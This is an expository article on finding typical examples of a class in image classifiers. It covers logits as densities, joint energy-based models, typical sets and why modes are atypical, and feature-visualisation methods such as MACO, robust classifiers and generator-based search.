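The first classifier's logits are the true log densities up to a constant, so maximising them finds the class means. With the second, the search never stops. The third is the worst, because its logit for B is highest at x = 5, where the same classifier assigns A a probability of 99.995%. More labelled data wouldn't help choose between the three classifiers, because their losses are equal on any dataset.

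The squared-norm penalty stands in for the missing log p(x). If λ is 1/2, the second classifier's penalised logit for A is x − x²/2. This equals the first classifier's logit plus a constant, so the search ends at the mean of A. It works only because the penalty has the right shape and strength for this example. For photographs, nobody knows the right penalty. The squared norm is a crude guess, and later feature visualisation methods use better ones.

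Ordinary training can settle the common level of the logits in its own way. In the example with logits 2, 1 and 0, the three rates are 0.335, −0.245 and −0.090, which add up to zero. *The Z-loss* (2016) notes that this always happens, so the loss never pushes all of an image's logits up or down together. Most networks compute the logits by multiplying the last hidden layer by one weight vector per class. Under plain gradient descent, the loss's updates to these vectors also add up to zero. Many people add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and then the sum of the vectors shrinks towards zero too. (An optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately can break this pattern.)

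The average logit then approaches the same constant for every image. Apart from that constant, the logit for c becomes log p(c|x) minus the average of log p(k|x) over all classes, so it depends only on the posteriors, not on how common the image is. If the logits have a fixed sum, the target's logit can rise only if the average of the others falls. In such a network, the search therefore still depends on the other classes, which Simonyan and colleagues left out the softmax to avoid.

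### What the logits of real networks contain

Despite the argument about h(x), an actual network's logits might still approximate log densities by accident. Srinivas and Fleuret tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their standard network classified 78% of test images correctly, but if its logits are read as log densities, noisy versions of the photographs are more probable than the originals.

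They also generated images by gradient ascent on the logits, starting from random images. An independently trained classifier assigned 59% of the results to the intended class. This rose to 73% when they retrained the original network with an extra term that fits the logit gradients to the data's density, though the network's accuracy on real images fell to 72%. Retraining with a term that had the opposite effect reduced the share from 59% to 16%. A simpler penalty on large gradients gave the highest share, 80%. None of the images looked realistic.

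Guessing would give 1%, so maximising ordinary logits does produce features that a second network recognises. But this is weak evidence that the images are typical, because fooling images also transfer between networks.

Goemaere's 2024 blog post *Classifiers as generators* includes a small demonstration on handwritten digits. Goemaere started from noise and minimised the cross-entropy for the class "zero". The classifier labelled the resulting image a zero with 99.9% certainty, but it didn't look like one. The cross-entropy loss is −f_c(x) + log Σ_k exp f_k(x), where the second term is the log-sum-exp of the logits. Goemaere then changed the plus to a minus, so that the search also raised the second term, and got a somewhat recognisable zero.

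The post is right that softmax measures relative confidence. The h(x) argument limits its other claims, that the logits measure absolute plausibility and that the log-sum-exp estimates log p(x) without any special training. Goemaere reasons that each class scores the image independently because it has its own weight vector, but the training loss only compares the classes with each other. Adding the same h(x) to every logit doesn't change the confidence, so training doesn't determine h(x). The addition does raise the logit objective by h(x) and the new objective by 2h(x), so the new objective depends more on h(x).

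A recognisable zero suggests that the level of the logits helped in that network, but it doesn't show that the level tracks log p(x). According to the post, the trick works well only with smooth activation functions. Also, once the logit for "zero" is clearly higher than those for the other digits, the log-sum-exp almost equals it, so the new objective is roughly twice that logit.

### Training the logits to be a density

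To make the level of the logits track how common an image is, Grathwohl and colleagues define

p(x, c) = exp(f_c(x)) / Z

where Z is the total of exp(f_k(x)) over all classes and all possible images. Summing over the classes gives

log p(x) = log Σ_k exp f_k(x) − log Z

so the log-sum-exp is the log density up to a constant. Dividing p(x, c) by p(x) gives back the usual softmax. But adding h(x) to the logits now changes the model, unless h is constant, so the three classifiers in the table would no longer be interchangeable. They call this a joint energy-based model, or JEM. The energy of an image is minus its log-sum-exp, which means that probable images have low energy.

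Training maximises log p(c|x) + log p(x) over labelled images. Cross-entropy takes care of the first term. Nobody can compute Z for images, but the gradient of the second term with respect to the weights doesn't require it. Writing L(x) for the log-sum-exp,

∇ log p(x) = ∇L(x) − average of ∇L(x′)

where the average is over images x′ drawn from the model. Each update thus raises the log-sum-exp on real photographs and lowers it on the model's own samples. The two parts cancel when the samples match the photographs.

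Grathwohl and colleagues draw samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which moves an image a step up the gradient of the log-sum-exp, adds a little random noise and repeats. They ran 20 such steps for each weight update, and each step takes about as much computation as one update of an ordinary classifier. To save steps, they kept a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples and usually continued from one of those, restarting from noise 5% of the time. In theory, their step size requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.41. They used 0.01 to speed up training, which makes the procedure close to plain gradient ascent and its samples only approximate.

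The main tests of the method used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The JEM classified 92.9% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network. Removing a normalisation layer caused most of that difference, since this change alone lowered accuracy to 93.6%. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measured sample quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images inside another network, with lower values being better. The JEM scored 38.4, while two purely generative models of the time scored about 25.

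A further experiment repeated the search from the previous section, starting from noise and raising the confidence in "car" until it passed 90%. The standard network's images were still unstructured noise at that point, whereas the JEM's showed parts of cars. The search used only confidence, which doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, so joint training must have changed the posteriors themselves on strange images.

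That change was inconsistent. When Grathwohl and colleagues compared photographs with images of random noise, the JEM assigned higher confidence to the photograph in only 41% of pairs, compared with 97% for the standard network, but its density was higher for the photograph in nearly every pair. A JEM can therefore still assign high confidence to noise, and its log-sum-exp can reveal this.

In a JEM, increasing one class's logit by gradient ascent with added noise is a valid way to sample from p(x|c). This resembles Simonyan and colleagues' procedure without the penalty. When Grathwohl and colleagues used it to draw samples during training, the images looked better to people but accuracy dropped to 91.2%. Selecting only the samples with the highest p(x) in each class also introduced a bias towards centred objects on white backgrounds.

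### Instability and newer versions

Training a JEM often breaks down. Now and then the buffer supplies a sample with far higher energy than the others. The resulting gradient is orders of magnitude too large, and the model diverges. Grathwohl and colleagues found no way to cap gradients or ignore unusual samples that prevented this without making the model worse. Lowering the learning rate, taking more sampling steps or restarting from a saved copy did help.

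The problem is still there. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (Knopov, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 40 sampling steps from the beginning. The best run came close to the original, with 92.88% accuracy and an FID of 44.46. But all four runs, including two with an alternative sampler, collapsed between epochs 115 and 132, before reaching the original's 150 epochs.

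Knopov also checked whether the density ranks CIFAR-10 photographs above photographs of house numbers, which the model hadn't been trained on. At the checkpoints measured in the two standard runs, it ranked the CIFAR-10 photograph higher in 34% to 61% of pairs, and in one run the ranking flipped back and forth during training. Grathwohl and colleagues had reported 67%. So even a log-sum-exp trained to be log p(x) can be a poor guide to which images are common.

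According to the survey of earlier work in *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), most later versions keep the sampling loop and try to make it more stable or less computationally demanding, while one replaces it with a separately trained generator. According to the same survey, researchers have tested JEMs almost exclusively on images. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep Langevin sampling but also train on adversarial images, which are photographs with small changes designed to mislead the classifier. Such changes should hardly affect how plausible a picture is. On CIFAR-10 they shifted the energy by an average of 10.18 in a standard network, 5.93 in the original JEM and 0.89 in the new model.

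In *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace Langevin sampling with a procedure that starts from unrelated images and moves them uphill on the log-sum-exp without adding noise. They then train the network to tell the results from real photographs, using a loss whose gradients can't explode in the same way, and train the classification part on adversarial images as well. They describe their model as the first energy-based hybrid to work on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, and report that its samples beat those of two strong diffusion baselines. Knopov cites an FID of about 9 for it on CIFAR-10.

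The more stable training has a drawback for finding typical examples. Yin and colleagues show that their model learns which images can occur, but not how common each one is. At the optimum, the log-sum-exp is zero for every image that occurs in the data, so the logit for c is log p(c|x). Stripes and crests both occur in the earlier example of the two species, so maximising the logit for A in an optimal model of this kind would again pick the rare crest.

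## Is the most likely example of a class a typical one?

With the true likelihoods of the two species, a search for the highest p(x|A) returns a striped animal, and six A's in ten are striped. Likelihood therefore seems to avoid the problem with confidence in this example, where each animal has a single marking with three possible values. But when an input has thousands of parts, as an image does, the most likely member of a class can be unlike nearly every actual member, even if the likelihood is exactly right.

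### A biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and someone tosses it 100 times and writes down the sequence. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. Each head that becomes a tail makes the sequence nine times less probable, so any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable than 100 heads. But there are about 17 trillion sequences with ten tails, so exactly ten tails come up in 13% of attempts.

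The same arithmetic holds for a class of animals with 100 independent traits, where 90% of members have the common version of each trait. The most likely member has the common version of all 100, while an ordinary member has the rare version of about ten.

Information theorists call the region where nearly all draws fall the typical set. They measure how improbable a sequence is by −log p(x), whose average over many draws is the entropy H. The typical set consists of the sequences that are about as improbable as the average one:

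|−log p(x) − H| ≤ εd

Here d is the number of tosses and ε is a small margin per toss. For the 100 tosses, H is 32.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A sequence with ten tails has a negative log-probability equal to H, while 100 heads has one of only 10.5 nats. With ε = 0.11, the set contains every sequence with 5 to 15 tails, which covers 94% of draws. With 10,000 tosses, the same margin allows 500 to 1,500 tails. These limits are more than 16 standard deviations from the expected 1,000, so practically every draw falls in the set. The all-heads sequence is 0.22 nats per toss away from the entropy at any length, so it is always outside the set.

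### Plain grey and static

The gap is much larger for continuous inputs with many dimensions. Suppose the 10,000 pixels of a 100 by 100 greyscale picture each independently follow N(0, 1), where 0 is mid-grey. The log density of a picture x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so it is highest at the origin, where every pixel is mid-grey.

The squared distance of a sample from the origin averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 141. The distance itself is close to 100, and more than 99% of samples lie between 98 and 102. The log density at a usual sample is about 5,000 nats lower than at the origin, but samples almost never fall near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. Moving out from a distance of 50 to a distance of 100 lowers the density by a factor of e^3750, but the volume of a thin shell grows by a factor of 2^9999, or about e^6931, which far more than offsets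 the lower density.

The mode of a high-dimensional Gaussian over pixel values can be a plain grey square, while every sample looks like television static. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) give this example in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, and conjecture that trained generative models behave similarly. One model, trained on small pictures of clothing, gave an all-black image the highest density of any input its makers tried, but they never saw it generate one. Another, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, but it never generated house numbers.

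Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed detecting unfamiliar data by checking whether its log likelihood is close to the usual value, rather than whether it is high. The test worked in several cases where a plain threshold had failed, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between kinds of model.

An input can be in the typical set without looking typical. Setting one pixel of the grey picture to 100 and leaving the rest at 0 gives a picture exactly 100 from the origin. It therefore has the density of a usual sample and belongs to the typical set, but it is a plain grey square with one extreme pixel.

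### The most likely weight of an animal

The mode has another problem, even in one dimension. Suppose the logarithm of an A's weight in kilograms follows N(0, 1), so the weight is log-normal. What is the most likely weight of an A?

A biologist who records log weights finds the highest density at 0, which is 1 kg. One who records kilograms has to convert the density:

density per kilogram = density per unit of log weight × |d(log x)/dx| = density per unit of log weight / x

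The factor 1/x is the Jacobian, which corrects for the logarithm stretching the scale at small weights and compressing it at large ones. In kilograms, the peak moves to e^(−1), or 0.37 kg, although 84% of A's are heavier than that. In the table, the rival class B is equally common and its log weight follows N(2, 1).

| Weight | Log weight | Density of A per unit of log weight | Density of A per kilogram | Confidence in A |
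|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 kg | −1 | 0.242 | 0.658 | 0.98 |
| 1 kg | 0 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.88 |
| 2.72 kg | 1 | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.50 |

Changing the scale moves the mode, but it doesn't affect the confidence column or random draws. The confidence column is the same for both biologists because the Jacobian multiplies the likelihoods of A and B equally and cancels in Bayes' rule. Drawing a log weight and converting it to kilograms gives the same mix of animals as drawing a weight directly.

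The mode in the grey picture example also moves when we change coordinates. If we describe each picture by its distance and direction from the origin, the Jacobian contains the distance to the power 9,999. The density then peaks at a distance of about 100, where the samples are, and is zero at the plain grey picture, where it was highest before.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) build a general argument on this in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Many anomaly detectors flag inputs with low density. Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, a detector's result shouldn't depend on how the input is encoded, just as an ideal classifier's doesn't. But density does depend on the encoding. If we replace every weight by its percentile, the distribution becomes uniform and every animal has the same probability density. Stretching a single coordinate can produce practically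 any ranking of densities. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can even swap the densities of an ordinary input and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The typical set has the same weakness because it depends on density.

Nobody stores photographs in encodings built to mislead a detector. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that the usual encodings are arbitrary as well, since they depend on how manufacturers tuned the camera and on later processing. (Pixel values are whole numbers, so a digital image strictly has a probability and not only a density. That probability then depends on where the encoding draws the lines between values.)

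A ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the encoding, so Le Lan and Dinh recommend ratios, provided that people can justify the second density. For a search within a fixed class, p(x) is an obvious choice, but p(x|c)/p(x) ranks inputs in the same order as confidence, as with the portraits from the 1920s. Maximizing this ratio therefore gives the same result as maximizing confidence, which favoured the crest.

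### The densest images in a diffusion model

Plain grey was the mode of an artificial distribution, but Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for the high-density images of diffusion models trained on real photographs. Two of their datasets, FFHQ-256 faces and a collection of churches, each show one kind of subject, so the density a model learns from either is practically the likelihood of an image given its class.

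At each noise level, a diffusion model estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log density of noisy images. A standard random sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a step that depends on the score, then adds a little noise. The high-density sampler of Karczewski and colleagues does the same until it reaches a chosen noise level, then continues with the same steps but stops adding noise.

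If the data were Gaussian, this procedure would end, with negligible error, at the most probable clean image given the noisy one. For the grey-and-static pictures, if the sampler switches when the added noise has a standard deviation of 1, each pixel in the most probable clean picture is half its noisy value, and the picture is about 71 from the origin. This picture is still static, only fainter, but its log density is 2,500 nats above a usual sample's. If the sampler switched earlier, at a higher noise level, it would end closer to plain grey.

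For photographs the method is an approximation, because following the mode exactly would require third derivatives of the log density. But when Karczewski and colleagues compared its results on CIFAR-10 at several noise levels with 512 ordinary samples that started from the same noisy image, none of the samples had a higher likelihood.

When the sampler switched at a high noise level, it tended to produce blank images. Moderate levels gave cartoon-like drawings, although the training sets contained no cartoons, according to Karczewski and colleagues. Low levels gave blurry pictures. An ordinary sampler practically never returns images with densities this high.

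They also blurred real face photographs and measured the likelihood again. Blurring always raised it, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images, the estimated likelihood had a 97% correlation with information content, measured by compressed file size, with smaller files having higher likelihoods. Six in seven of these images were blurred, some of them heavily, so this figure overstates the correlation among ordinary photographs.

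In a follow-up, *Devil is in the Details*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) used a larger model of ImageNet without the artificial blur. The correlation reached 84% and was strongest for the density of partly noised images, not finished ones. This model works on a compressed encoding instead of pixels, so the tendency for plain images to have higher density isn't limited to densities over pixels. They also found that the range of likelihoods differs considerably between classes, such as "fox" and "whistle", so a likelihood that is ordinary for one class can be unusual for another.

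### Why plain images have high densities

The most likely example of a class can be atypical, because detail spreads probability over many versions of an image. Suppose that 1% of goldfish photographs have a plain background, which comes in a thousand distinguishable versions, and the other 99% have gravel, which comes in 10^100 versions because every stone can lie differently. If the versions of each background are equally common, a particular plain photograph has a probability of 10^(−5) and a particular gravel photograph about 10^(−100). The most likely photograph therefore has a plain background, and is about 10^95 times as likely as any particular gravel photograph, even though 99% of goldfish photographs have gravel. The samples to which the JEM assigns the highest density show a similar bias, with centred objects on white backgrounds.

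This reasoning concerns true probabilities. A trained model can also assign high likelihoods to images that hardly occur in its training data. In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) tested DenseFlow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods. Its average negative log-likelihood, where lower means more likely, was 3.4 for real ImageNet photographs, 2.5 for artistic renditions of the same kinds of object and 1.2 for sketches, which are rare in the training data. They had also generated deliberately unusual members of each class, and these averaged 2.8, so DenseFlow assigned them higher likelihoods than the real photographs too.

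*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, by Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), suggests that the networks, rather than the gravel effect, are responsible for a good part of the tendency for simple images to get high densities. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of network and found smooth, uncluttered images at the top. They then trained new networks on only the training image with the lowest density, a very complex one. The new networks ranked the test images in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.96 for a network that predicts an image pixel by pixel and 0.84 to 0.89 for a flow model.

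A single cluttered image is no evidence that simple images are common, so much of the ranking must come from the networks or from how people compute a density from them. One exception to the pattern was DINOv2, a network trained to represent images rather than generate them, whose rankings had almost no correlation with those of three generative models. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution of CIFAR-10.

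*Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) reports the opposite for its model of ImageNet, which gives sharper images higher probability than blurrier ones. The evidence is a display of the test images with the highest and lowest densities. Both findings could be right, because this display compares different photographs, whereas Karczewski and colleagues compared images with blurred versions of themselves. But the result is a reason not to assume that likely images are always blurry.

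Real photographs also fit the thin-shell description less well than static does. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) estimated the log probabilities of images in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* and found that they vary substantially with image content. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) extends their method and applies it to 50,000 ImageNet test images. The histogram of log probabilities has a second peak because greyscale photographs are much more probable than colour ones under the model. In a greyscale image, one colour channel determines the other two, so the image can vary in far fewer ways. A narrow band around the average log density would therefore exclude many ordinary photographs. For images, the typical set is more useful for explaining why the mode is a bad example than for testing whether a particular image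 is a good one.

A similar problem arises with text. Adding log p(prompt) to the prompt search keeps it from ending in gibberish, but each further token makes a prompt less probable. Suppose, for illustration, that each token lowers the prompt's log probability by 3 nats. A natural sentence of 20 tokens that gives the completion a probability of 0.60 scores −60.5, while a four-token fragment that gives it only 0.05 scores higher, at −15. The maximum will tend to be short and bland, and Lu and colleagues report that the strings to which language models assign the highest probability are often repetitive or have very little content. Someone who wants prompts that typically precede the completion should sample from p(prompt | completion) instead of maximising it.

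### What a single draw can show

Sampling from p(x|c) differs from maximising it, and a better model or a longer search doesn't remove the difference. Maximising returns the single input with the highest density, whereas sampling returns each kind of input as often as it occurs in the class, so 17 trillion individually improbable sequences together come up more often than one probable sequence. With an accurate model, 99 in 100 sampled goldfish have gravel behind them, but those found by maximising have none.

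To the extent that the model is accurate, a single draw shows a complete member of the class, with traits that can occur together. For the class with 100 traits, about ten in the draw will be the rare version, and the draw doesn't show which ones. It also doesn't show what distinguishes the class, since other classes may share most of the same traits.

A few more draws help a great deal with the common traits. If we take five draws and choose the majority version of each trait, fewer than one trait in 100 will be wrong on average. The resulting composite is close to the most likely member, which makes the mode a fair list of what is common in this class even though almost no member matches it. (It works because the traits are separate and independent. A pixel-by-pixel majority over five goldfish photographs would be a smear.)

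Seeing a rare trait takes far more draws. We would need 299 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crested A, which is what a search on confidence finds first.

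## How does feature visualisation keep its images close to real ones?

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, means optimising an image so that a chosen unit of a network responds as strongly as possible. When the unit is a class output, this is the kind of search that produced the fooling images. To get recognisable pictures, people add a second term, and most of their methods maximise something like

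log p(c|x) + λ log p(x)

The first term measures the evidence for the class, though many methods use the logit instead. The second term, weighted by λ, rewards realistic images. Nobody can compute log p(x) exactly for photographs, so every method uses a substitute, and the choice of substitute is the main difference between methods.

If λ, the weight on realism, is too low, the search returns an oddity, and if it is too high, the search returns a generic input that may not even belong to the class. In the example of two species with three markings, the search for A still returns a crest when λ is below about 0.064. Between 0.064 and 2.1 it returns stripes. Above 2.1 it returns spots, the most common marking across both species, although the classifier gives a spotted animal only a 33% probability of being an A.

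At λ = 1 the sum equals log p(x|c) plus a constant, so the search returns the most likely member of the class. The most likely image can be nearly blank, so even a perfect realism term wouldn't guarantee a typical example. In practice, people tend to choose λ by looking at the results.

### Exaggerated stereotypes

Chen, Lauze and colleagues (2011), in *Towards exaggerated image stereotypes*, stated this compromise early and explicitly. They wanted an image that emphasises the patterns a two-class classifier relies on but could still plausibly come from the class. Their objective adds a discriminative term and a generative term, each with its own weight:

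λ_d log p(A|x) + λ_g log p(x|A)

The generative term is the density of images in the class, not of all images. A poster on the same work, *Towards the Exaggerated Image Stereotypes*, also allows the likelihood ratio p(x|A)/p(x|B) in place of the posterior.

The classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant, which finds the weighted sum of features that best separates two classes relative to the spread within them. A sigmoid function turns this sum into an approximate posterior. The density is a multivariate normal distribution fitted to the class. Gradient steps then change a starting image until the objective stops improving.

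If both classes share a covariance matrix Σ, the result has a simple form. The classifier's gradient points along Σ⁻¹(μA − μB), and the density's gradient is −Σ⁻¹(x − μA). At the maximum the two balance, Σ cancels, and

x = μA + (λ_d/λ_g) (1 − p(A|x)) (μA − μB)

The stereotype is therefore an average A, pushed further away from the average B. This exaggerates the difference between the species and leaves everything else at the average. In the bird example, maximising confidence alone made the wings longer and the legs shorter. The stereotype has longer wings but average legs, because the density term cancels the effect of short legs on the classifier's confidence.

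Giving the classifier term more weight increases the exaggeration, but only slowly. For the two bell curves centred at 1 and −1, equal weights give x = 1.17. Making the classifier term's weight ten times larger gives 1.68, and a hundred times larger gives 2.46. The increase is slow because the confidence gradient shrinks as x moves further out. The likelihood ratio's gradient does not shrink, so using the ratio instead puts the stereotype at x = 3 with equal weights and at x = 21 with a weight of ten.

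Chen and colleagues applied the method to handwritten ones and sevens, using the 28 by 28 pixel intensities as features. They also applied it to female and male faces, using the parameters of an active appearance model, which describes a face by a set of numbers for its shape and texture. They evolved male stereotypes from female faces. With a shared covariance, the objective has a single peak, so every starting face would lead to the same stereotype if the search ran to the end. The poster leaves better classifiers and more faithful assumptions about the distribution to future work, and later methods for deep networks have needed both.

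### Smoothness and random shifts

The squared-norm penalty of Simonyan and colleagues amounts to assuming that each pixel is drawn independently from a normal distribution, which describes photographs poorly. The penalty keeps pixel values small but does nothing to reduce noise in the pattern. Later penalties, such as total variation, act on the pattern. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is low for smooth images and high for static.

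Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) review these penalties in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Some researchers blurred the image after every step, which also removes real detail such as edges. Others used a bilateral filter, which smooths areas but keeps edges, or smoothed the gradient instead of the image. Smoothing the gradient slows the build-up of fine patterns, but they can still form if the gradient consistently points towards them.

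Feature visualisation can also transform the image at random before each gradient step, shifting it by a few pixels, rotating it slightly or rescaling it. The search then maximises the average response over many slightly different views. For example, a fine checkerboard might excite a unit only when its black squares fall on particular pixels. Shifting it by one pixel swaps black and white and reverses the effect, so the checkerboard gains nothing on average. A broad red patch that excites the unit will do so almost equally after any small shift. These transformations change the class evidence rather than the realism term, so they don't estimate log p(x), but they rule out many of the patterns that make images look unnatural.

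This recipe is still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines the squared norm, total variation and random transformations to picture features inside a network.

### Optimising waves instead of pixels

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* (2017) popularised these techniques and added a change of coordinates. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, in which low frequencies describe broad areas of light and colour and high frequencies describe fine detail. Olah and co-authors optimised the coefficients of the waves instead of the pixels, and multiplied each one by a weight that is larger for low frequencies.

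Each wave's weight scales both its gradient and its contribution to the image. Under plain gradient ascent, a wave with ten times the weight therefore changes a hundred times as fast for the same slope. Fine patterns can still form, but they grow slowly because their weights are small, so a search of limited length produces mostly broad structure.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use a short version of the procedure that starts with random wave coefficients and repeats four steps 1,000 times: turn the coefficients into an image, apply a random transformation, compute the gradient of the unit's activation, and adjust the coefficients to increase that activation. The resulting images for a small convolutional network showed ladybirds in clusters, while those for a vision transformer were more diffuse. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the wave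 representation with suppressing noise. But their listed algorithm has no frequency weights, and without them plain gradient ascent follows the same path on waves as on pixels, apart from the step size. Any cleaner images must therefore come from the random transformations or from some detail missing from the listing.

According to Fel and colleagues, Olah and co-authors needed at least a dozen transformations for VGG, a network from 2014, and no number of them is enough for modern networks. When Fel and colleagues used the method to maximise the logits of a vision transformer, the images had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs.

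Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO, fixes the amount of energy at every frequency. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO averages the magnitudes over a set of natural photographs such as ImageNet and keeps them constant. At each step it combines them with the current phases to form an image, takes a random crop, adds a little uniform noise, and moves only the phases in the direction that increases the unit's response. Fel and colleagues chose to optimise the phases because experiments on human vision indicate that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values to optimise and makes λ unnecessary.

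Fixing the magnitudes also avoids one of the problems with modes. A squared-norm penalty is lowest for a uniform grey picture, so it pulls the search towards one. MACO's images all lie at the same distance from uniform grey. If photographs followed a Gaussian distribution in which each wave varied independently, with these average magnitudes, every image MACO can reach would have the same density, and the search would have no pull towards a blank picture. But an image can have the right magnitudes and still look nothing like a photograph. If all the phases are zero, for instance, the crests coincide in one place and the image is a single bright spot.

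MACO also produces a transparency map from the gradients it already computes during the search. It averages these gradients at each pixel over the whole search and fades out the areas where the average is small, leaving visible the parts of the image that mattered most to the unit's response.

### Changing the classifier instead of the search

The methods so far restrict the image and leave the classifier unchanged. Another option is to train a classifier whose gradients are less noisy. Fel and colleagues link the fine patterns to a network's sensitivity to adversarial examples, and note that they are less common in networks that are robust to adversarial changes. In 2019, Santurkar and co-authors used robust classifiers to synthesise images without a separate generator.

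To train a robust classifier, a program alters each training image within a small radius to raise the loss, then trains the network on the altered image. A faint pattern that flips an ordinary network's classification would raise the loss greatly, so training reduces the network's response to it. Afterwards, small changes to an image have little effect on confidence, so a search has to make large changes to raise it much, and people are more likely to be able to see large changes.

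The birds show why the direction improves too. Suppose an adversary can shift a bird's measurements by up to 0.32 standard deviations in any direction. An ordinary linear classifier for species A has weights proportional to 1 for wing length and −0.8 for leg length. The linear classifier that makes the fewest errors against this adversary has weights in the proportion 1 to −0.4. Its formula replaces Σ⁻¹(μA − μB) by

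(Σ + κI)⁻¹(μA − μB)

where I is the identity matrix and κ grows with the adversary's strength. (Here κ is 1.) A search on the robust classifier therefore shortens the legs only half as much for the same increase in wing length. As the adversary's limit approaches 0.5, half the distance between the means, the direction approaches the mean difference and the legs stay as they are.

Srinivas and Fleuret's comparison fits this account, since a simple penalty on large gradients gave them the highest share of images that a second network recognised. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports a related result, that explanations agreed better with human reasoning when the network was 1-Lipschitz, meaning its output can't change by more than its input does.

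But we learn little about what an existing network responds to by looking at images from a robust replacement, because robust training removes some of the patterns that the original network depends on. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants pictures of goldfish, who can use whichever network gives the best ones.

### Searching inside a generator

Rather than discourage unrealistic images, a search can choose only among images that a generator draws. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G that turns a code z, a list of 4,096 numbers, into an image. They looked for the code that maximises

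f_c(G(z)) − λ‖z‖

The gradient runs from the class's logit back through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed, and only the code changes.

The generator came from earlier work, where it was trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of a late layer in CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. Training rewarded it for matching the original's pixels and features, and for fooling another network that tried to tell its images from real photographs. Codes that differ greatly from those of photographs can still produce odd images. Nguyen and colleagues therefore clipped every number in the code to between zero and a limit based on the codes of real images, which improved the pictures substantially.

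Many of the results look almost like photographs. Nguyen and colleagues searched at random through settings of λ, step size and number of steps, and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was. The generator also worked for networks trained on other data, such as a classifier of 205 kinds of scene. But the images got worse as the classifier's design differed more from CaffeNet's; they were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet.

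Even with a generator, maximising a class's logit gives different images from maximising its confidence. Maximising logits gave Indian and African elephants that were nearly impossible to tell apart, which is unsurprising because the logit objective doesn't include rival classes. In a preliminary test, maximising the softmax output instead gave distinctive patterns for each elephant, though these were hard to interpret.

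The images also lacked variety. For the cardoon, a thistle-like plant, nearly every search ended with a close-up of a single plant on a green background. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) found that these images resembled the nine training images that activated the class unit most, while randomly chosen photographs of cardoons were much more varied. The generator had made the images realistic, but the search still led mostly to one kind of cardoon image.

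### Adding noise to the search

To get more variety, the Plug and Play paper replaced maximisation with approximate sampling. Each update has three parts:

x_new = x + ε₁ ∇log p(x) + ε₂ ∇log p(c|x) + noise

The ε₁ term moves the image towards images in general, and the ε₂ term moves it towards higher confidence in the class. Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε₃ keeps the image from settling at a peak. Earlier methods are special cases of this update. Without the ε₁ term and the noise, it produces fooling images. With a Gaussian p(x) and no noise, it becomes a search with a squared-norm penalty.

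The prior term needs only the score, ∇log p(x), and a denoiser can supply it. If R(x) is the output of a network trained to remove Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then

∇log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

for small σ. Take a single pixel that follows N(0, 1), and σ = 0.1. The best denoiser turns a value of 2 into 1.980. The difference, −0.020, divided by 0.01 is about −1.98, close to the true score of −2.

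The amount of noise determines whether the update maximises or samples. For the pictures whose 10,000 pixels each follow N(0, 1), suppose every step adds 0.005 times the score. Without noise, each pixel shrinks by 0.5% per step, and the picture ends up plain grey. If each step also adds noise of standard deviation 0.1, the noise balances the shrinking when the pixels have a variance of almost exactly 1, so the picture becomes static at a distance of about 100 from grey, like a real sample. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, it becomes very faint static at a distance of only about 10.

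For an exact sample from p(x|c), ε₁ and ε₂ must be equal and very small, and the noise variance must be twice their value. This is Langevin sampling, which the joint energy-based models also used. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues applied the update to the generator's codes, with settings far from these. Their best version had ε₁ = 0.00001, ε₂ = 1 and noise of only 10⁻¹⁷, which is too small to change a code value near 1 in single-precision arithmetic. More noise often made the images worse.

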